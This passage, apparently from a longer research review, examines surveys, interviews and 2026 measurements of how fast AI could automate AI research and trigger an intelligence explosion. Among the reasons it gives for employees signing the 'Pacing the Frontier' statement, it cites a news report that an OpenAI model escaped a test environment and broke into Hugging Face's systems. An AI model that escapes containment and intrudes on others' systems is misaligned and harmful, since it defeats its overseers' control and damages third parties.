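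The same two-year medians can also be read as a serious warning. A 10% to 20% chance of such a large change is high by the standards governments apply to other dangers, and two years is a short time for them to act. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to a dramatic speed-up within two years, and the same chance to no such speed-up within thirty. In 2016, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a speed-up within two years at 50% or more. Asking for probabilities at fixed numbers of years may also have made the answers too low.

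People may write 10% when they mean "almost certainly not". In an earlier study led by Ezra Karger, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were lower by a factor of nearly a million after seeing example odds for rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. In the 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, Grace replies that somebody who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She was defending the answers about extinction, but her point applies even more strongly to 10%. Many people did use the bottom of the scale for vast superiority in 2016.

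Both interpretations are reasonable, and they don't contradict each other. The typical researcher considered it most likely that takeoff would take more than two years, and quite possibly decades. But a one-in-ten chance of a takeoff that leaves no time to prepare is too high for planners to ignore.

Respondents were divided over whether AI progress should slow down. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current pace and 38% chose faster, though 70% of those who answered another question wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Mowshowitz finds this split understandable, since people who didn't expect HLMI until 2047 had little reason to slow AI down in the 2020s. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in the survey that Sandle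 reported favored slowing or stopping frontier development, although the questions and respondents differed.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast this

All of these interpretations assume that researchers' guesses have some predictive value. Being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting what happens decades later, especially when the outcome also depends on economics, energy and law. Grace and colleagues raised this objection in their 2017 paper, citing a long-term study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

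They also gave reasons for optimism about expert forecasts. Individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been quite regular over long periods, and experts can use those trends. Combining many people's predictions also tends to be more accurate than relying on one person chosen at random.

Both reasons are weaker for the years after HLMI. Nobody has data from a world in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, so researchers can't extend a trend from it, and existing trends might break when HLMI arrives. Combining forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share. If many respondents imagined HLMI as weaker than its definition, as the much later dates for FAOL suggest, surveying more people would not correct the error.

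The answers may also be unreliable. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, respondents disagree so widely on many questions that most of them can't be close to the truth, and small changes in wording can greatly change the results. Mowshowitz suspects that respondents chose not to think too hard about the world after HLMI and assumed life would continue more or less normally.

In the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but she gives two reasons to collect them. First, people have often assumed that nobody working in AI is worried about existential risk, and even uncertain guesses can show that this is false. Second, guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already betting on what will happen. Grace argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated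 guesses of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

Her first reason applies well to takeoff. Even if the 10% median is inaccurate, it shows that researchers don't dismiss a rapid takeoff, as long as it reflects what they believe. Her second reason supports asking AI researchers but not relying on them alone. Economists, for example, know more about how quickly firms adopt new technology, which could matter as much to the speed-up as anything about AI itself.

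Researchers' record on nearer events gives some indication of how they might be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is evidence against assuming that skilled general forecasters would do better than AI researchers on questions about AI.

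If researchers also underestimate the pace of change after HLMI, their forecasts could need a large correction. Doubling the underlying rate throughout the curves would raise the chance of vast superiority within two years from 10% to 19%, and it would reach even odds after about 10 years instead of 22. The chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years would rise from 20% to 36%, with even odds after about four and a half years. Todd's comparison can't show whether this correction is justified, because it covers a year and a half of progress before HLMI, and the survey answers are about the decades after it.

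## Why researchers disagree about an intelligence explosion

ESPAI respondents gave answers without reasons, so two researchers who both called the argument for an intelligence explosion "unlikely" may have had different objections. One might expect companies to run short of computing power, while the other might doubt that machines will come up with good research ideas. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 AI researchers to explain their views (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

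Most of the 25 researchers expected AI to take over a growing share of AI research. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and whether each improvement would speed up the next one enough for progress to keep accelerating.

### How the interviews worked

Field and colleagues looked for researchers at frontier AI companies and people who had published on recursive improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from MATS, a training program that also funded the work.

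Nine participants were academics, seven worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) and four had left such companies. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions. Participants discussed how they expected AI to speed up AI research and whether this would feed back on itself. They then discussed whether companies would release such systems, how dangerous the systems would be, and what governments could do. The interviewer defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. The argument in ESPAI includes a tenfold threshold and a five-year limit, which this definition lacks, so a participant could accept one and doubt the other.

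Twenty-five interviews are enough to find most of the common reasons. If one in ten researchers held an objection, a random group of 25 would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of including at least one of them. Field and colleagues improved their chances by asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

The interviews are a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view. People who write papers about recursive improvement probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues. Field also worked alone to develop the categories for the answers, and used Anthropic's AI model Claude to classify some of the participants' positions. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the answers the same way.

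Who was asked and how the question was worded affected the best-known result, that 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. By contrast, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named out-of-control AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

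The two results are compatible. The larger survey dates from the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, as Tech Brew (2025) points out. It also asked respondents for their single greatest worry without suggesting a topic. The 25 interviewees, by contrast, had been talking about automated AI research for much of an hour when the interviewer asked how its risks compared with others.

### What they agreed on and where they split

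Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. AI first helps people write code faster, then handles parts of research projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) also reports that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The other nine expected large obstacles.

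Nearly all participants accepted that recursive improvement is possible, though the paper counts one exception in one place and two in another. But in 16 of the 25 interviews, the participant expressed doubt about explosive growth at some point. A participant could raise a doubt and still think an explosion likely.

Of the 25 participants, 12 expected AI to match human AI researchers and 16 had doubts about explosive growth, so at least three did both. At least 11 of the 20 who considered automated AI research a top risk also had these doubts. Worry about automated research is therefore weak evidence that a researcher expects an explosion. Eighteen participants worried that automated research would make other AI risks worse, and 17 worried that institutions would adapt too slowly. Both could happen with a much smaller acceleration.

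In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of 25 participants expected AI systems that can do research to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. Their detailed results don't match this. Only 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. Even adding the six mixed answers to the ten gives only 16.

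The abstract's count may be looser, perhaps including people who expected companies to sell a weaker version and keep the best one. Field later repeated the 50% and 20% figures but not the 17, so ten out of 20 is the safer number.

Participants gave competition as the main reason for secrecy (12 interviews), since a public model would also speed up rivals' research. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do research. However, ten thought companies would need the revenue from releasing their models. If companies keep their models internal, more computing power will go into the feedback loop, and researchers elsewhere will have less evidence about whether it is working.

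### Reasons to expect fast progress

The usual case for fast progress starts with programming. One company researcher argued that a model that is really good at coding is already close to being very good at AI research. Field argues that AI is likely to improve quickly at this kind of work because a computer can check whether code runs, which makes it easier to train AI on programming than on literature or art. AI companies are also working to automate research, and their engineers can judge research better than they can judge poetry.

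The same company researcher expected a large gain once models could reliably evaluate their own answers, because human time would then stop limiting progress. Suppose an experiment runs for 12 hours, and people take another 48 to study the result and set up the next one. If AI did their part in minutes, each round would take about 12 hours instead of 60, and the team could run about five times as many experiments. Any further gain would have to come from shorter experiments, more experiments at once, or better choices about what to test.

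One professor thought automated research might not need brilliant ideas, because AI could search through the huge number of choices that go into building a model, keep what works and continue from there. The professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, given enough computing power.

Several participants also relied on a trend reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, and finds the longest tasks that AI can complete. One participant assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months and thought AI might need five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. That would take 20 months, until about the spring of 2027.

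The trend is good evidence that AI will be able to do more research work, but weaker evidence for an explosion. A quantity that doubles every four months grows at a steady percentage rate, whereas in an explosion the doubling time itself would keep shrinking. Field reports that the doubling time has averaged six months since 2019 and, in some analyses, about four months since 2024. This shortening is consistent with an explosion, but larger budgets or new training methods could have caused it without any help from AI systems doing research.

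### Reasons to expect slow progress

Participants mentioned computing power more often than any other constraint, in 11 interviews. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more computing capacity, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. A company that could run a million AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for their experiments, and running the researchers would take up some of those chips.

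How much a fixed supply of chips would limit progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If progress depended only on the number of experiments, having a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would not speed it up. If researchers and experiments were equally important and could partly replace each other, so that progress rose with the square root of each, the same increase would make progress ten times as fast.

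The second assumption seems closer to how research works. Good researchers find bugs before a run starts, stop failing experiments early and learn what they can from small models. An improvement that halves the computing needed to train a model also lets a company train twice as many on the same chips. A fixed number of chips therefore limits research less than it might seem to. It limits the largest tests most, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. One PhD student said an idea from automated research would count as a milestone only if it worked in a model with around 30 billion parameters.

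Slow experiments are a separate problem, because more chips don't always make them shorter. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, there can be only four generations a year. Progress also depends on the size of each gain. Four gains of 20% would roughly double AI's research ability in a year, while four doublings would multiply it by 16. Training runs this long would therefore rule out an explosion in days, but still allow very fast progress over a few years. Progress could be much faster than that only if many of the gains came from changes that don't need a new training run, such as better tools for an existing model.

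Field and colleagues don't count how many participants mentioned diminishing returns, but they cite the AI researcher François Chollet as a critic who expects diminishing returns to prevent a rapid explosion. AI's fast progress so far can't settle this question, because companies have also been adding researchers and chips. If progress stays equally fast while both grow tenfold, that could mean new ideas are becoming much harder to find. People who agree about past progress can still disagree about an explosion, because they differ over whether automation would add researchers and experiments fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

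Five participants mentioned data, and one company researcher thought it might limit how far AI can improve itself. Data is probably less of a problem in programming and mathematics, where AI can generate new exercises and check its own answers, than in subjects where a person has to judge the result.

Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research to do, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. Deciding what to research is the most plausible example of a task that resists automation, and any share of the work left to people limits how much research can speed up.

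Participants meant different things by this skill. Some thought that AI lacked creativity. The same PhD student doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce ideas that change a whole field. That objection has since become much weaker. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in a 2026 comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* that AI was already making "frontier math breakthroughs", which surely require some original ideas.

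Two other participants thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence against this objection, because a computer can check a proof even if no one could tell beforehand whether the approach was promising, whereas testing an idea for training AI may require an expensive experiment. The PhD student added that even experts with decades of experience find it hard to choose the few ideas that will matter, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

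Research judgment also affects how much computing power, the most commonly mentioned constraint, would limit progress. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. An AI that chose ideas at random would need about a hundred experiments for each success, while a scientist whose choices worked one time in twenty would need about twenty. The AI would therefore need five times as much computing power to keep up. If one in five of the AI's choices worked, it would need only a quarter as much as the scientist.

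Another participant, a company researcher, thought recursive improvement was already happening and would continue gradually, whereas people often imagine it will begin one day when somebody gets it working. If it is already underway, progress may never suddenly take off.

Researchers don't agree on how to combine these constraints into a forecast. Conitzer (2026) considers recursive self-improvement plausible with today's AI but argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are not yet clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. This is partly why people who agree about what AI can do now still disagree about an intelligence explosion.

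### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs and were more skeptical of explosive growth. Neither group was unanimous. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one participant at a frontier company expected gradual change.

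The gap between company researchers and academics could partly be chance, because the groups had only seven and nine people. If six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if company researchers and academics in general held the same views. Recruitment could also have widened the gap if more of the company researchers came through MATS contacts, who may be unusually interested in AI risk.

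Participants on both sides recognized the divide. Field reports three explanations they gave for it: company researchers see progress up close, believers are more likely to join companies, and companies have reasons to exaggerate.

The first explanation has some support. Company researchers use models before the public does, and one said that objections they had heard for years inside a company "just turned out to be false". Todd also compared forecasts and found that AI experts in general underestimated recent progress, while company leaders did not. But experience with unreleased models is most useful for judging how soon AI can do research. In 2025, nobody at a company had seen a feedback loop run without people, so company researchers had no comparable advantage in judging whether one would lead to an intelligence explosion.

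Selection could produce the same gap even if working at a company taught people nothing. Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world has a reason to join a company building it, and several participants had seen committed believers leave universities to do so. The best test would be to ask the same researchers before and after they change jobs. The four former company researchers had mixed views. Doubters may be more likely to leave, or people may feel freer to doubt once they have left, but four people are too few to tell.

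Incentives affect both groups. AI companies need investors, and claiming that AI will soon improve itself makes a company look valuable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes one such claim and the doubts about it. The interviews were anonymous, so participants had little to gain from impressing investors, though employees may come to believe their company's claims.

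In universities, the pressure is instead to avoid the subject. One PhD student said that academics who raise it risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics might fear losing funding. Another PhD student believed that most AI researchers don't think about the problem at all. If that is right, some academic skepticism comes from inattention rather than a considered objection.

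A professor from China said that companies there are "very application oriented" and rarely discuss an intelligence explosion. Those companies need money too, so if this one person's impression is right, the need to attract investors can't fully explain why companies elsewhere discuss one.

Differences in knowledge are the most convincing explanation for the gap over whether AI can automate research, but selection and workplace culture seem more important in explaining the gap over an explosion. The divide may also affect how to interpret ESPAI, because industry researchers were underrepresented among its 2023 respondents. If they find an explosion more plausible than academics do, the survey somewhat understates how plausible the field as a whole finds it. The effect could be small, since many industry researchers don't work at frontier companies.

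### Statements and surveys since the interviews

*Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement signed by at least 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or rate of acceleration, and it doesn't use the term "intelligence explosion".

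A researcher who gave ESPAI's median answers could sign this without changing their mind, since a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up is surely a real risk. The signers also ask only for tools that would make a later slowdown possible, not for an immediate pause.

Some of them go further in their personal comments. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, refers to "the coming intelligence explosion", and Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the point at which AI can build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines is more cautious and writes that the statement helps people recognize a "possible need" for coordination as automated research speeds up progress.

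The number of signatures doesn't show what share of company researchers agree, because nobody has counted those who saw the statement and chose not to sign. The signers' motives are also hard to separate. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that the week before, an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some people may therefore have signed mainly because of security. The report adds that critics suspected leading companies of wanting regulation for competitive reasons.

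OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, so their employees took little risk by signing. But Meta's chief scientist signed even though Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, publicly opposed this approach on the same day, so loyalty to an employer can't explain that signature.

Two months later, 22 researchers from universities and companies warned of an intelligence explosion in a joint paper. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They use the term for several years of technological progress happening within months, according to a Korean news article, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). The paper shows that some prominent academics share the companies' concern, but it can't show how common that view is in universities because the researchers chose to write it together.

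The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 appeared under a headline about self-improving systems, but its main result measures support for slowing or stopping frontier development, not how many people expect an explosion. The 25 interviews show that people can consider automated AI research one of the most urgent risks and still doubt that it would lead to explosive growth.

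## Forecasts of acceleration once AI research is automated

ESPAI's superiority and speed-up questions measure time from HLMI, when machines can do every task. AI research is only a small part of those tasks, and nearly all of it happens on computers. Suppose AI systems take over AI research in 2028, but no robot can rewire an old house as well as an electrician until 2034. ESPAI's two-year period would then run from 2034 to 2036 and miss the first six years of an acceleration that began in 2028.

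Many forecasters therefore start from the automation of AI research instead. The joint paper by Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others, which GovAI published in September 2026, explains why. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These systems would not need to be able to do unrelated work, such as rewiring a house.

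### When machines could do an AI researcher's job

ESPAI has one forecast of this earlier event, because the FAOL group considered four occupations, including AI researcher, before giving a date for all occupations.

Depending on the question's wording, the median answer in 2016 was either a 50% or a 10% chance that the job of AI researcher would be automated within fifty years, by 2066. Both answers put automation later than the combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which reached 50% in 2061. These forecasts are inconsistent, because HLMI can by definition do every task, including AI research.

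Grace and colleagues report that respondents in the later editions expected machines to be able to do the work of AI researchers earlier than the 2016 respondents had, but the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the forecast date for AI researchers' work moved earlier by about 22 years, and the combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI by thirteen years.

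If some respondents imagined that people would still be doing AI research when HLMI arrived, the first two years they pictured after HLMI may have included a wait for that research to be automated. Their answers about those years would then be lower than those of someone who took the definition of HLMI literally.

Respondents expected AI to do individual parts of the job much sooner. In 2023, they gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model with further training) without help by 2028. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. It is consistent to expect AI to do many research tasks soon and the whole job much later, but a gap of decades would mean a long period in which AI does most of the research and people do the rest.

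### The 2025 pilot survey

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about what would happen if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people who had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress. METR calls the second group "experts" but warns that they don't represent AI experts in general.

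The survey measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train an AI model with how efficiently its algorithms use that power. The increase in effective compute between an old model and a new one is the factor by which a team would have to multiply the old model's computing power to match the new model using only algorithms from the old model's time. The team would have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. For example, if the new model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

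Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Matching six years of growth in two means tripling the growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Using the lower figure for computing power, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year (4 × 3), or about three-million-fold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow 1,728-fold (12³) each year.

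The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements to models after their initial training, such as teaching them to reason.

Participants then supposed that AI had achieved various results, and forecast again.

| Supposed result | Experts | Superforecasters |
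|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended research projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | Some much more skeptical |

The RE-Bench result made little difference because many participants already expected it by 2027. One participant worried that companies would train their models to do well on the benchmark, and another thought the benchmark did not measure novelty or open-ended planning.

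Supposing that AI could manage the month-long projects raised the superforecasters' forecasts more than the experts'. The superforecasters' median chance of a tripling was 8% overall and 18% if AI managed the projects. Someone who gave both of these answers must have thought the chance of AI managing the projects was at most about 44%. If they had put it at 60%, their overall forecast would have been at least 0.6 × 18%, or about 11%. An expert who answered 20% overall and 20.5% if AI managed the projects could have been nearly certain that it would, or could have thought that the projects had little to do with acceleration.

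METR concludes that a result on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups about acceleration. The medians end up close together, but the groups had eight and ten people, so one or two different answers could have moved either median by several points.

The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but disagreed about its effects. They also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Most experts took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to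 prevent the worst outcomes. Like the economists who forecast modest growth even with very capable AI, the superforecasters doubted that faster AI progress would quickly change the physical world.

### How much of the work AI does

AI companies began to report in 2026 how much of their research they had automated. GovAI cites Anthropic's figure that by August, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. By September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

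These figures measure the work AI does, which can grow much faster than the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people spent all their time on the other 74%, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if AI mostly did work that people would otherwise have skipped.

Figures on code output are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that lines of code per engineer per day had risen to eight times their former level by the second quarter of 2026. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

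Researchers' own estimates are lower but also doubtful. Anthropic staff said the Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, while the median estimate for an earlier model in February was two times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the gain is that large and cites an estimate of about 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

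Experiments are a better test, but they have become difficult to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers now took 18% less time with AI, although the 95% interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Developers who rely on AI every day have little reason to accept tasks they might have to do without it, so the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were less likely to be in the experiment. The true gain could therefore be larger than the estimate.

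Progress can accelerate before any of these measures reaches 100%. METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

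The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent improvement look faster than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

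Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the public models alone, but not once Anthropic's internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the current acceleration in progress, and guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

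Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions are not evidence that the acceleration was smaller than METR reported.

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Benzinga (2026), the company did not believe in August that its research was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) instead describes the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The difference in wording matters because a total of 1.9 times is close to a doubling,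 but an AI contribution of 1.7 times is further from one.

METR's result is well short of the acceleration in its 2025 pilot, which required six years of progress in two years. If the year to October 2026 brought two years' worth of progress, the next year would have to bring four to meet that standard. This comparison assumes that the old rate at Anthropic equals the rate for the whole field in 2018–2024, and that gains in the index are proportional to growth in the logarithm of effective compute. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but we can't tell from the measured doubling whether it will.

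### When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take for progress to keep getting faster even if a company added no people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. AI would have to improve research by enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Their condition multiplies three numbers, each of which economists call an elasticity (the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%):

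return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become in the long run for a given increase in research effort. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a faster one. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the number of people and chips keeps growing.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first number as roughly 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year. Research effort must therefore double each time efficiency doubles for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate. The third number, about 6.5 on their scale, implies that doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, so those 4.5 points must make research twice as productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the break-even level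 at about 15% more research effort per point, or closer to 17% if the gains compound.

This example assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, that the numbers of people and chips never change, and that twice the research effort produces an advance in half the time. If each ECI point adds 9% to research effort, 4.5 points add about 47%. That is less than the doubling needed to keep the pace, so the second doubling takes about 1.4 years and the third about 1.8. The feedback loop therefore fades, and ten doublings take roughly 57 years.

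If each point instead adds 20%, 4.5 points multiply research effort by almost 2.3. The second doubling then takes about 0.88 years, and the first ten take about six years in total. In theory, any number of doublings would fit into a little over eight years.

The 9% in the first case is a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as the Mythos survey suggests, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, the gain per point would be 3%. Both figures probably overstate the gain in research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments.

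However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If productivity rose from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, each of those points raised it by 19%, which is above the break-even level. Cunningham and colleagues don't have the data to rule this out, and they think the effect per point has been increasing. They ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. GovAI's paper recommends requiring companies to report similar information to governments.

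A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal while companies keep adding people and chips. If the product of the three numbers is 0.5, an initial gain of one unit leads to another half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. Progress ends up, and stays, twice as fast as it would have been without the loop. METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that never becomes self-sustaining, but it would also fit the early part of a true explosion.

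The product can fall again after it has passed 1. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that stage to zero, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would only have doubled. Further progress would then depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It seems most likely for work that a computer can easily check. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test at Anthropic in which AI models rewrite training code to make it run faster. The speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Gains that large on one piece of code don't mean AI could improve every other part of model development as much.

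The acceleration could also be limited to a few kinds of work. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, mathematics and software without getting much better at the work that makes up most of the economy, where results are harder to test.

Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This second loop is slower than the one through algorithms, but it could push the total above 1 even if better algorithms alone would not.

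### Forecasts from November 2026

METR's assessment changed some forecasts within days. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. The most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They estimate that METR found a speedup of that size.

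In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. This means an AI company would rather give up all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. Under the same assumption, they gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

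They reached the first forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending researchers' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it would normally be, because they rely heavily on data from one company. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecasts are probably too early.

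Other forecasters drew more moderate conclusions from the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

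*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary, Erdil thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil puts it at 10–20% over the next three years, which would run to November 2029.

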